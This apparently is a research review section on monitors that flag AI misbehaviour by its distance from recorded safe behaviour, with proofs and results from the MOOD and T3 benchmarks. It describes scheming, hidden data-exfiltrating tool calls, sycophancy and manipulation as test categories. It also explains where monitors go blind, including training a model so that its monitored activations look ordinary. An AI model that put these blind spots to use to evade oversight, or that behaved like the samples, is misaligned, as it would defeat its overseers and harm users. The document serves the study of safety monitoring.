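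Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task, could remove distinctions that do not help with the new task. This matters for monitors such as that of Feng and colleagues, which computes Mahalanobis distances on the activations of a fine-tuned guard model. In the image experiments, however, the information often survived. The models pretrained on ImageNet-21K kept their advantage after fine-tuning on the 1,000 standard classes. When Garrepalli fine-tuned a CIFAR-100 network with a different training objective, the oracle's AUROC stayed at 0.789, but the AUROC of an isolation forest, another standard outlier detector, fell from 0.510 to 0.417. Fine-tuning can therefore make a practical score worse without removing the information that an oracle uses.

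*Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano et al., 2025) shows that training can also defeat a monitor by making a language model's monitored representations look ordinary.

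## What can be proved about detecting the unseen

The detection failures in the image experiments came from particular networks and datasets, so a better method might have avoided them. Only a proof can settle whether some method could catch every novel failure. Researchers have proved that nearest-neighbour distance is the best possible score in some circumstances, and that no method can succeed in others. The results are compatible because they make different assumptions about where failures lie relative to safe data.

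### Distance as an estimate of density

The density of safe data at a point is the share of safe cases in a small region around it, divided by the region's volume. A nearest-neighbour lookup estimates this quantity. The ball centred on a new case $z$ that just reaches its $k$-th neighbour contains $k$ of the $n$ stored examples, so the estimate is

$$\hat p(z)=\frac{k}{n\,V(r_k(z))},\qquad V(r)=c\,r^m ,$$

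where $m$ is the data's intrinsic dimension and $c$ is a constant that depends only on $m$.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 examples in a plane and $k=5$. If the fifth neighbour is 0.1 from $z$, the disc reaching it has area 0.031, and the estimated density is $5/(1{,}000\times0.031)\approx0.16$. If the fifth neighbour is 0.2 from $z$, the estimate drops to a quarter of that. A larger distance always means a lower estimate, so raising an alarm when $r_k(z)>\tau$ is the same as raising one when the estimated density falls below $k/(nc\tau^m)$.

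The density estimate can be poor when vectors have many dimensions. Sun and colleagues cite a bound on its error with two terms, $(k/n)^{1/(d-1)}$ and $\sqrt{1/k}$, for normalised vectors of $d$ numbers. The first term arises because the ball averages the density over its volume, and the second because the ball contains only a few examples. With a million stored vectors of 1,024 numbers and $k=50$, the second term is 0.14 but the first is 0.99. A monitor only needs to rank the densities, so it may do better than this bound suggests.

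### The cost of coverage

The same formula gives the number of examples it takes to cover the safe region more finely. Solving it for the distance gives

$$r_k \approx \left(\frac{k}{n\,c\,p}\right)^{1/m},$$

where $p$ is the true density. For fixed $k$, halving the typical distance therefore takes $2^m$ times as many examples.

| Intrinsic dimension | Growth in the store to cut distances by 10% | Growth in the store to halve distances |
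|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 times | 4 times |
| 5 | 1.7 times | 32 times |
| 10 | 2.9 times | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 8.2 times | about 1 million times |
| 50 | 194 times | about 10¹⁵ times |

At an intrinsic dimension of 20, a designer with 10,000 safe conversations would need about 10 billion to halve the typical distance from an ordinary case to its nearest example. Enlarging the store is therefore a very slow way to expose failures that lie close to safe examples. If ordinary cases lie about 0.6 from their nearest example and a failure lies 0.3 from one, the store would have to be about a million times larger to expose the failure.

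For the same reason, shrinking a store does less damage than one might expect. At an intrinsic dimension of 20, discarding 99% of the examples increases typical distances by only 26%. Sun and colleagues searched a random 1% of the ImageNet training images and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10 to match. The share of novel images that passed rose by less than one percentage point. Shrinking the store would do more damage for a rare kind of safe conversation, because all its examples might be discarded.

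### When flagging low density is optimal

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of new cases are failures, and let $p_{\text{safe}}$ and $p_{\text{fail}}$ be the densities of safe cases and failures. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a case at $z$ is safe is

$$P(\text{safe}\mid z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{safe}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{safe}}(z)+\varepsilon\,p_{\text{fail}}(z)} .$$

An ideal monitor would flag a case when this probability falls below some level $\beta$. A safe store can be used to estimate $p_{\text{safe}}$, but it contains no information about $p_{\text{fail}}$. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that failures never occur where safe data are dense and are equally likely to occur anywhere else. The probability then depends only on $p_{\text{safe}}$. They prove that a nearest-neighbour lookup with the right threshold makes the same decisions as the ideal monitor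 using the estimated densities.

The right threshold depends on how common failures are and how thinly they spread, which a designer does not know. The theorem also assumes that the monitor never passes a failure, because in the proof failures can occur only below a certain density, and the monitor raises an alarm below that same density.

A one-dimensional example shows what happens when this assumption fails. Suppose 90% of safe cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% are spread evenly between 1 and 10. Their density is 0.9 in the first range and about 0.011 in the second. The table gives results for a monitor that uses these exact densities, flags the cases with the lowest density first, and breaks ties at random.

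| Where the failures lie | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Best possible recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 1 and 10 | 0.95 | 10% | 10% |
| Evenly between 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.45 | 0% | 100% |

The assumption holds in the first row, so no monitor could do better, yet this one still misses nine failures in ten. In the second row, the failures lie where safe data are densest, and the monitor ranks them as safer than a tenth of the safe cases. A monitor that flagged only the interval from 0.50 to 0.51 would catch every failure and wrongly flag 0.9% of safe cases, but nobody could find that interval from safe data alone.

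### Low density is not the same as abnormality

Density is probability divided by volume, and volume depends on the coordinates. Suppose safe cases have a coordinate $x$ between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, so they are sparsest near 0. Replacing $x$ with $y=x^4$ is reversible and keeps the cases in the same order, so no information is lost. But it squeezes the values near 0 together and pulls those near 1 apart, so the density becomes $1/(2\sqrt y)$, which is highest near 0. A monitor that flags the sparsest 1% of safe cases would flag those with $x$ below 0.1 if it measured density in $x$, and those with $x$ above 0.995 if it measured density in $y$.

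Multiplying one coordinate by 10 is less harmful because it divides the density by 10 everywhere, which leaves the order of the true densities unchanged. It can still change which stored examples are nearest. But neural networks stretch some regions more than others from one layer to the next, so the same conversation can lie in a sparse region at one layer and a dense region at another, even if both layers contain the same information about it.

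The ratio $p_{\text{fail}}/p_{\text{safe}}$ doesn't have this problem, because a reversible change of coordinates alters both densities by the same factor. The ideal monitor uses this ratio, but computing it requires knowing where failures occur. Assuming that failures are spread evenly does not avoid the difficulty, because failures spread evenly in $x$ are not spread evenly in $y$, so the assumption is as much about the encoder as about the failures.

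### Separated failures and contaminated stores

In *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019) assume a gap between normal and anomalous cases instead of an even spread of failures. They study an unlabelled collection in which each example is anomalous with probability $\varepsilon$. In a safe store, $\varepsilon$ would be the share of records that are unnoticed failures.

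They place almost no restriction on the anomalies, but the normal region must be bounded, separate from the anomalous region, and free of thin ridges and sharp points. More precisely, a small ball of radius $r$ around a normal point $x$ must contain at least a share $a(x)\,r^m$ of the normal cases. A further technical condition rules out empty shells around the ball that reaches the $k$-th neighbour.

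Let $\eta$ be the width of the gap and $f=k/n$ the share of the collection that counts as neighbours. The argument for the distance to the $k$-th neighbour then has three steps:

1. A ball of radius less than $\eta$ around an anomaly contains no normal cases, so it holds at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. If $f>\varepsilon$, the anomaly's $k$-th neighbour must be at least $\eta$ away.
2. A normal point $x$ reaches its $k$-th neighbour within a distance of $\big(f/[a(x)(1-\varepsilon)]\big)^{1/m}$.
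3. Wherever this distance is less than $\eta$, the normal point scores lower than every anomaly.

The third step holds deep inside the normal region, where $a(x)$ is large. Mistakes can occur only near the region's boundary, where normal cases are sparse.

The requirement that $f>\varepsilon$ determines how many neighbours a lookup needs when its store contains unnoticed failures. If the store contains 50 copies of one failure, $k$ must be at least 51. At an intrinsic dimension of 20, raising $k$ from 1 to 51 increases typical distances by only about 22%, so the protection has little downside except for rare kinds of conversation.

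These steps use true probabilities, but a monitor has only a sample. Gu and colleagues prove that when the method scores examples already in the collection, the error shrinks at a rate that does not depend on vector length. Their bound for new cases, which a monitor has to score, does depend on vector length. With 10,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers, it allows an error of more than 100 percentage points in the share of data that a ball contains, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing its main term to one percentage point would take about 30 million examples. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the proof does not establish that.

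A gap alone is also not enough if density varies a lot within the normal region. A single distance threshold misses an anomaly that lies just outside a tight cluster, at a distance that would be ordinary in a sparser part of the data. The local outlier factor can detect such an anomaly because it compares a point's distances with those of its neighbours. In simulations, however, it often missed some members of a small cluster of anomalies that plain distance detected. On six real datasets, it beat the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours on the three with the longest vectors and lost on the other three.

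### What is impossible

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask more generally whether any method that trains only on safe examples can succeed. They call detection learnable if some method's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of safe examples grows. The same rate of improvement must apply to every combination of safe data and failures under consideration.

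Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if every combination is possible. One obstacle is overlap. Suppose half of all safe cases and half of all failures have identical representations. If failures make up 10% of new cases, it is best to pass the shared representations, which gives an error of 5%. If failures make up 90%, it is best to flag them, with the same error. The safe examples look the same in both situations, so a method has no basis for choosing, and the wrong choice gives an error of 45%. Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though it does not depend on how common failures are.

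Fang and colleagues show that even when safe inputs and failures don't overlap, detection remains unlearnable for a neural network of fixed size if there are infinitely many possible inputs. In ordinary classification, a network's limited flexibility makes learning possible because examples of both groups quickly rule out bad boundaries. Here the training examples are all safe, so they cannot rule out a boundary that lets failures through.

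Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that removing all limits on the classifier doesn't help either. Any finite set of safe examples leaves gaps, and all the failures might lie at a single point in one of them. A method that passes cases in the gaps may miss every failure, while one that flags them may flag nearly every new safe case.

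They show that if a share $\alpha$ of new cases are failures, no method can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for all non-overlapping combinations. Passing every case, which is the same as having no monitor, gives an error of $\alpha$. When 1% of cases are failures, the guarantee can therefore be no better than 0.99%, compared with 1% without a monitor.

### Conditions that make detection learnable

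Positive results need stronger assumptions, and Garov and Chaudhuri also relax the definition of success. Under uniform learnability, a designer can state in advance how many safe examples will be enough for a given accuracy, whatever the safe data and failures are. Under non-uniform learnability, the method eventually stops with an accurate rule, but nobody can set a limit in advance on how many examples it will need. The table gives their results for data with two or more dimensions. Every row assumes that safe cases and failures occupy separate regions.

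| Additional assumption | Eventually learnable | Sufficient number of examples known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance $\tau$ | Yes | Only if the safe region has a known maximum width |
| Safe density or failure density changes smoothly, with known limits | Yes | Only if the safe region has a known maximum width |
| Safe region is convex | No | No |
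| Safe region is convex and safe cases have a density | Yes | No |

With a known gap, the method is a simple lookup that passes a new case if it lies within $\tau$ of a stored safe example and flags it otherwise. It catches every failure, however few examples are stored, because no failure lies that close to a safe case. Storing more safe examples only reduces false alarms. Fang and colleagues likewise note that the k-nearest-neighbour detector succeeds under such a gap if the space is bounded.

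If the safe region can be arbitrarily wide, no fixed number of examples is enough, by a counting argument. Suppose there are $3N$ possible cases, all farther apart than $\tau$, of which $2N$ are safe and $N$ are failures. A method given $N$ safe examples has no information about the remaining $2N$ or more cases. Passing them all would miss every failure, while flagging them all would wrongly flag at least half of the safe cases. When failures are less than a third of new cases, the method's guaranteed error is no better than that of passing everything.

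A known maximum width makes the number of examples needed finite, but it may still be too large to be practical. If safe cases evenly fill a 20-dimensional cube with sides ten times as long as $\tau$, the store needs more than $10^{21}$ examples before the lookup passes even half the safe cases. Real conversations cluster and would need fewer, but the store would still need examples near the safe cases it is meant to pass.

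Smoothness can replace the gap because it limits how abruptly a density can change. If the density of failures is zero at safe points and can rise only gradually, small balls around the safe examples contain few failures. If instead the safe density is smooth, it must fall towards zero near failures, so regions where it is high contain none and a density threshold works.

Convexity means that any point between two safe representations is also safe, so the method passes everything inside the smallest convex shape that contains the examples. Assuming convexity is hard to defend for conversations, because a point midway between two clusters of acceptable behaviour may not represent anything acceptable.

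### Whether a designer can check the conditions

Some of the conditions are easy to meet or test. Dividing every vector by its length keeps all representations within a distance of 2 of each other, which gives the maximum width. Reviewing a random sample can put an upper bound on the contamination of a safe store. If reviewers find no failures in 300 records, they can be about 95% confident that failures make up less than 1% of the store. In a store of 10,000 records, that means fewer than 100 failures, so a designer could set $k$ just above 100. The bound holds only if reviewers recognise the failures they see, which is harder for kinds that nobody has described.

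Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable without overlap if the number of possible inputs is finite and the set of classifiers is large enough. A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but a vector of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can take up to $2^{65{,}536}$ values, far too many for the result to be useful in practice.

The gap is the most important condition for a safe store, and safe data cannot confirm it. One recorded failure within $\tau$ of a safe example disproves it, but even if every recorded failure is farther away, a novel one may lie closer. Choosing a tiny $\tau$ is not a practical fix, because the lookup would then flag almost every new case unless the store were enormous. Smoothness is no easier to verify, since a finite sample cannot rule out a narrow dip or spike between the examples, and there are no examples of novel failures to measure.

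All these impossibility results concern the worst case, as if an opponent chose the safe data and the failures after seeing the method. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because real data are less adversarial, and they propose studying average cases instead. That approach may be reasonable for accidental failures, but it is less reassuring when training or an attacker pushes a model's representations towards those of ordinary behaviour, where the monitor is least likely to flag failures.

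## Measuring distance from recorded safe behaviour

A detector that compares new behaviour with stored safe examples can catch every novel failure if all failures are at least some minimum distance from safe behaviour, but safe data cannot confirm that they are. Researchers can test this assumption for a particular kind of failure by excluding it from all the data the detector learns from. Across these tests, measuring distance from safe data catches anywhere from almost none to almost all of the failures. The strongest results come from tests in which the harmless cases resemble the stored examples and the harmful ones come from a different source, so a detector can score well without recognising anything unsafe.

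### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to measure how many unfamiliar failures a monitor catches. Existing guard models were trained on large safety datasets, so outsiders cannot be sure which failures are new to these models. The benchmark therefore includes a restricted training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and the team trained its own guard models on it. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests to an assistant. A language model wrote the replies under instructions to show a given level of harmful intent. Another model scored how harmful each reply actually was, and that score determined the label.

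The test data include 2,160 safe and 784 unsafe conversations of the same kind as the training data, plus seven kinds of failure that the training set leaves out:

- **Jailbreaks** (583 conversations). One asks how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, with the letters of the request swapped according to a simple code.
- **Tool-use deception, missing tools** (1,458). The assistant pretends to have a tool or conceals an error. In one conversation, an attempt to create a playlist fails and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
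- **Tool-use deception, hidden calls** (1,488). In one conversation, the user asks whether 17 is prime. The assistant emails out the user's profile and chat log, then answers the question correctly.
- **Insecure code** (1,998). The assistant writes code with a security hole.
- **Scheming** (1,006). The assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy** (2,203). The assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
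- **Controlling** (1,499). The assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful choices.

Jailbreaks, tool-use deception and insecure code come with unusual prompts. Scheming, sycophancy and controlling are unusual replies to familiar kinds of prompt.

To check whether the failures were absent from training, Feng and colleagues had a language model look for each kind in samples of the guard model's training data. It flagged matches in less than 1.5% of conversations for five of the seven kinds, but in 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling. They attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the checking model. Controlling is also the failure their guard model caught most often, so any real overlap would inflate that result.

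Each monitor's threshold allows 1% false positives, or about 22 of the 2,160 safe test conversations. Because this count is small, the actual false positive rate on similar conversations could be from about 0.6% to 1.4%.

### Adding distance to a guard model

The distance detector computes each new conversation's Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations, using the guard model's last-layer vector for the last token. The benchmark never scores this distance alone. It adds the distance to the guard model's own score:

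$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the largest value that does not reduce recall on the familiar unsafe conversations, so choosing it requires no examples of the unseen failures.

Another detector uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gives the $t$-th of $T$ tokens a probability $p_t$, given the tokens before it, then

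$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big).$$

The team fine-tuned a language model on safe conversations for this purpose, so a high perplexity suggests that a conversation is unlike them.

The table gives recall at the 1% threshold for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Test conversations | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
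|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Tool-use deception, missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Tool-use deception, hidden calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
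| Average over the seven unseen failures | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, of which every version catches about 90%. Excluding them lowers recall by about seven percentage points but makes the improvement from adding distance slightly larger.

Adding Mahalanobis distance raised the published average for all six language models in the study, by between 2.6 and 7.6 points. With both detectors added, a monitor built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model with no detector. However, each of the six monitors with Mahalanobis distance caught at most 3.6% of the missing-tool deceptions, 8.5% of the hidden calls and 3.2% of the insecure code.

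The improvement from adding Mahalanobis distance also depends on the false positive rate. For Gemma 2 9B, it raised average recall by 12.2 points at a false positive rate of 2%, but by only 1.2 points at 0.5%. These figures are approximate, because their source table gives 43.1% instead of 44.8% for the same monitor at 1%.

Adding perplexity to the guard model lowered its recall on hidden calls from 2.8% to 0.1%. Feng and colleagues explain that only a few tokens in such conversations are improbable, so averaging over the whole text dilutes the signal. Suppose each token in a 500-token conversation has $-\log p_t = 2$, which gives a perplexity of 7.4. Raising ten tokens to 8 increases perplexity only to 8.3, while raising 200 tokens to 3 increases it to 11.0. Perplexity is therefore better suited to detecting flattery, which affects many tokens slightly, than a single suspicious function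 call.

Two alternatives that didn't measure distance did worse on average. Taking the highest score from five guard models gave 37.1%, because the five produced very similar scores. The other alternative used a general instruction-following model to rate how well each conversation complied with written rules. It caught 14.7% of the hidden calls, more than any other method, but averaged only 18.2%. It sometimes gave safe conversations very poor ratings, so the threshold had to be extreme to keep false positives at 1%. When the team built the same monitor on the other five language models, it caught nothing.

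### What the activation plots show

To see why distance helped more with some failures than with others, the team took 200 conversations from each test set and plotted their vectors from the 32-billion-parameter guard model along the directions of greatest variance. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line running from safe to unsafe. The sycophancy and controlling conversations also fell along this line, but those involving tool-use deception and insecure code fell far from it.

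Feng and colleagues conclude that distance helps most with failures far from the line. This holds for the relative change in recall, but much less for the number of failures caught. For the model in the plot, recall on insecure code rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase. Recall on controlling rose from 86.3% to 92.5%, a relative increase of only 7%, but its gain of 6.2 percentage points was nearly twice that on insecure code. The largest gains in percentage points were on jailbreaks (22.2) and scheming (18.6).

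The weighted sum may explain why the monitor misses nearly all tool-use deception even if it lies far from the line. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 4. A conversation that the guard model scores at −2 raises an alarm if its distance exceeds 60, but one scored at −6 needs a distance above 100. The guard model may score tool-use conversations so low that even a long distance cannot lift the sum above the threshold. Recall for distance alone would settle this, but the paper does not report it.

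Another explanation is that the guard model's vectors do not separate these failures enough from safe conversations. Some unseen failures also look familiar in the plot, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the model has collapsed distinctions that did not matter in training. The image network that could not tell dogs from cats had the same problem.

The team compared six versions of the distance, using the average, the maximum or the last of the token vectors from either the original language model or the guard model. The guard model's last-token vector gave the published average of 44.8%, while the other five versions gave between 39.3% and 40.6%. Fine-tuning therefore helped here, although Ganguly and colleagues cite work in which it made novel inputs harder to detect. The paper compares the versions only on the unseen failures themselves, so 44.8% may be slightly optimistic for a designer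 who has to choose a version without them.

### From Mahalanobis distance to nearest neighbours

MOOD includes no nearest-neighbour detector, so any conclusion about one is an inference from its results. A nearest-neighbour lookup on the same vectors would also miss any failure whose vector is nearly identical to those of safe conversations. For other failures, either method could outperform the other.

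The familiar conversations vary mostly along one line, and that variation would dominate the distances in a plain nearest-neighbour lookup. The lookup would therefore probably catch fewer small departures in other directions, but it could do better on failures in the gaps between clusters of safe conversations. Neither possibility gives much reason to expect that switching to nearest neighbours would raise recall from 2.7% to a useful level.

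### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues used their 500 harmless Swahili conversations to measure the false alarms caused by flagging whatever is unfamiliar. At the same thresholds as before, the guard model flagged none of them. With perplexity added it flagged 10.9%, and with Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4%.

The same monitor caught only 2.7% of the missing-tool deceptions. Translating a harmless conversation therefore made it look far more suspicious than lying about a failed function call did. The result also shows that a large enough distance can override a guard model's judgement that a conversation is safe. Unless the guard model was much more confident that the tool-use conversations were safe, their distances must have been much shorter than the Swahili conversations' distances.

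Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the safe data reduced the false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. Although 7.6% is still well above the 1% target, the reduction is striking for so few examples. The formula for Mahalanobis distance explains it. Suppose the safe data contain $n$ conversations, and that translation into Swahili shifts every vector by roughly the same amount in the same direction, which puts it at a distance $D$ from the average. Adding $m$ Swahili examples increases the variance in that direction, so the squared distance due to the shift falls from $D^2$ to about

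$$\frac{D^2}{1+\frac{m}{n}D^2} < \frac{n}{m}.$$

With $n=40{,}000$, $m=20$ and $D=150$, the squared distance falls from 22,500 to about 1,840. If other variation adds 4,900 to both squared values, the total distance drops from 166 to 82, within the paper's typical range of 50 to 100.

A nearest-neighbour lookup would probably benefit less from the same 20 examples. It does not learn that Swahili is an ordinary direction of variation, so a new Swahili conversation passes only if it is close enough to the stored ones. If the intrinsic dimension is 20 and Swahili conversations are as varied as the rest, a new Swahili conversation would typically be about 46% farther from the nearest of the 20 examples than an English conversation would be from its nearest neighbour among 40,000. If $k$ is above 20, some of the $k$ neighbours would also have to come from outside the new examples.

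The repair is also risky because twenty unnoticed failures in the safe data would make similar failures look ordinary in the same way. Developers would also need examples of each new kind of harmless conversation, and a common kind would cause many false alarms before they added those examples.

### Neighbour counts from three text encoders

Ganguly and colleagues report far better results with T3, a detector that examines prompts instead of whole conversations. Its main safe set has about 40,000 prompts from public instruction datasets. Three text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) turn each prompt into a unit vector.

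For each encoder, T3 describes a new prompt by four numbers. Let $m$ be the number of stored safe prompts. Around each one, draw a ball that just reaches its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour. Around each new prompt, draw a ball that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the same batch. The four numbers are then:

- **Precision:** 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one stored prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise.
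- **Density:** the number of stored prompts' balls that contain the new prompt, divided by $km$.
- **Coverage:** 1 if the new prompt's ball contains at least one stored prompt, and 0 otherwise.
- **Recall:** the share of stored prompts inside the new prompt's ball. This is unrelated to a monitor's recall.

The three encoders together give twelve values. T3 fits a statistical model to the values that safe prompts produce and scores a new prompt by how unlikely its values are. One version uses a mixture of bell curves, and the other uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around the safe values.

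Coverage and recall differ from an ordinary lookup because they depend on the other prompts in the batch. Suppose an attack lies 1.0 from its nearest stored safe prompt. If the batch contains many similar attacks, its $k$-th nearest new prompt may be only 0.6 away. The ball of that radius around the attack contains no stored prompts, so coverage and recall are both 0. If the attack arrives among ordinary prompts instead, its $k$-th nearest new prompt may be 1.1 away, so the ball contains a stored prompt and coverage is 1. The same attack, compared with the same store, therefore looks less suspicious when it arrives without similar attacks.

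Ganguly and colleagues tested how much these two features contribute. On four benchmarks, the full detector missed between 0.1% and 1.6% of harmful prompts. With only precision and density, which do not depend on the batch, it missed between 21% and 35%. The smaller version better indicates how T3 would handle a rare failure.

T3's recall feature also depends on batch size. For safe prompts, its expected value is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of new prompts. With $k=5$, that is 0.0005 in a batch of 10,000 but 0.16 in a batch of 32. Fitting the statistical model to one batch size and then using another would therefore give misleading scores. In a test during text generation with batches of 32, T3 slowed generation by only 1.5% to 6%, but the test did not measure how many failures it caught.

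### Plain nearest neighbours on the same prompts

Ganguly and colleagues define their published error rates as the share of safe prompts flagged, but the numbers do not fit that definition. In one test the rate is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. In another it is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. The rates therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector wrongly flags 5% of safe prompts. If so, the improvements reported as fewer false alarms are actually fewer missed harmful prompts.

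The table compares T3's SVM version with a plain nearest-neighbour distance under this interpretation. The first six test sets contain toxic or hateful text, and the other six contain harmful requests or jailbreaks. Neither detector learned from harmful examples.

| Test set | AUROC, nearest neighbour | AUROC, T3 | Missed, nearest neighbour | Missed, T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.800 | 0.968 | 87.9% | 17.2% |
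| Davidson | 0.772 | 0.991 | 94.3% | 3.5% |
| HASOC | 0.831 | 0.963 | 82.4% | 18.6% |
| HatEval | 0.837 | 0.990 | 80.6% | 4.1% |
| OffensEval | 0.803 | 0.994 | 90.0% | 2.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.804 | 0.968 | 83.0% | 16.7% |
| AdvBench | 0.425 | 0.958 | 100.0% | 17.3% |
| BeaverTails | 0.221 | 0.608 | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| HarmBench | 0.560 | 0.810 | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.672 | 0.862 | 95.6% | 45.4% |
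| MaliciousInstruct | 0.379 | 0.759 | 100.0% | 68.0% |
| XSTest | 0.450 | 0.580 | 100.0% | 87.6% |

Plain nearest-neighbour distance missed at least 80% of harmful prompts in every set at a 5% false positive rate. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on four of the last six sets, so harmful prompts in those four sets tended to lie closer to the stored safe prompts than ordinary safe prompts did. Mahalanobis distance did worse, with AUROCs between 0.224 and 0.536 on the last six. This is probably because many harmful prompts are worded as plain instructions, much like the stored safe prompts.

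T3 can score well even when harmful prompts are closer to the safe examples than other safe prompts are. Its statistical model flags any improbable combination of values, so it can also flag a prompt with unusually many safe neighbours. This may be how it reached 0.958 on AdvBench. But it also makes an alarm harder to interpret, because the prompt may not be far from the safe examples.

On unseen harmful requests and jailbreaks, T3's recall ranged from about 12% to 83% across test sets. The version that uses a mixture of bell curves did better than the other version on BeaverTails (AUROC 0.728) and XSTest (0.679) but worse on JailbreakBench (0.759). DuoGuard, a guard model trained on labelled examples, outperformed both versions on BeaverTails (0.853) and XSTest (0.842).

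T3's results also depended on the encoder. The SVM version missed 2% of the harmful text in OffensEval with a smaller encoder, but 41% with a 4-billion-parameter one. A larger encoder therefore does not always make unfamiliar harm easier to detect.

### Unsafe prompts or a different dataset?

In most of these tests, the harmful prompts come from the benchmark and the safe ones from the instruction datasets that also supplied the store. OffensEval and HatEval consist of social media posts, while the safe prompts are mostly requests to an assistant. A detector could therefore achieve a high AUROC by separating the two styles, without detecting any hatred. Testing it on harmless posts from the same source would show whether this happens, but the main tests include none.

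The same doubt applies to T3's results on specialised topics. Using a safe set that covered general topics, T3 reached AUROCs of 0.995 on harmful prompts about code and 0.998 on harmful prompts about human resources. Ganguly and colleagues interpret this as evidence that harm has a consistent geometric signature, but a detector that flagged every question about human resources would produce the same result. They also report that when the safe set contained only mathematics, nearly all methods easily detected prompts about philosophy, literature or cooking, so a difference in topic alone is enough for a near-perfect score.

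Another test used HILL, a jailbreak method that disguises harmful requests as questions from a student. T3 caught 44 of 46 such prompts, with an AUROC of 0.98. However, its safe examples came from Dolly, a general instruction dataset, so it may have responded to the student-like phrasing rather than the harmful content. Harmless questions with the same phrasing would have been a useful control.

The prompts in WildGuardMix have separate labels for harm and adversarial wording, but the test counted every adversarially worded prompt as harmful, even if its content was harmless. The reported AUROC of 0.888 therefore partly measures the detection of unusual wording.

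Two tests control better for the source of the prompts, and they give very different results. One uses OR-Bench, which contains harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. With 3,500 of the harmless prompts as its safe set, T3's SVM version reached an AUROC of 0.934 and missed 25% of the harmful prompts. A simpler score based on five nearest neighbours reached 0.790 and missed 71%. Style and topic therefore probably do not explain all of T3's success, although the harmful and harmless prompts may still differ in ways unrelated to harm.

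In the other test, the safe examples were the preferred replies in HH-RLHF and the harmful ones were the rejected replies to the same requests. The two sometimes differed by a single word, and their cosine similarity exceeded 0.95. Every method scored about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues point out that many of the preferred replies are also toxic, so this is not a fair test of separating safe from harmful text. It does show how the methods perform when the examples no longer differ in source and the labels depend on small changes in wording.

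### Why the language results differ from MOOD's

T3 gave almost the same results in every language tested. On toxic prompts in 14 languages, the SVM version's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. On a second benchmark, which covers nine languages, the other version's stayed between 0.947 and 0.960. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that a detector built on safe English text works across languages. This seems to conflict with the result in MOOD, where 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations were flagged.

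MOOD presents harmless conversations in an unfamiliar language, while the T3 test uses harmful prompts in each language, with no separate false positive rate for harmless ones. A detector that flagged everything in Japanese would have a high AUROC on harmful Japanese prompts but be useless to Japanese users. Consistently high scores across languages could therefore come from detecting either harm or a foreign language.

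T3 and MOOD also differ in their safe data and vectors. For the language tests, T3's safe set was 30,000 prompts from OpenAssistant, a multilingual collection, and the paper describes no step for removing languages other than English. If the set contained safe prompts in Japanese or Russian, T3 would not be an English-only detector. Its encoders may also place translations of the same text close together, whereas MOOD used a guard model trained to classify English conversations. T3 may therefore raise far fewer false alarms on foreign languages than MOOD's detector does, but confirming this would require tests with harmless prompts in each language.

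### Language models with deliberate quirks

A third set of experiments makes the harmless test cases unfamiliar as well. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions in two ways, depending on the name in the prompt. If the prompt contained one of 16 names in the "Alice" role, the model was supposed to answer correctly. If it contained one of 16 names in the "Bob" role, the model was supposed to follow a faulty rule that gave the right answer only some of the time.

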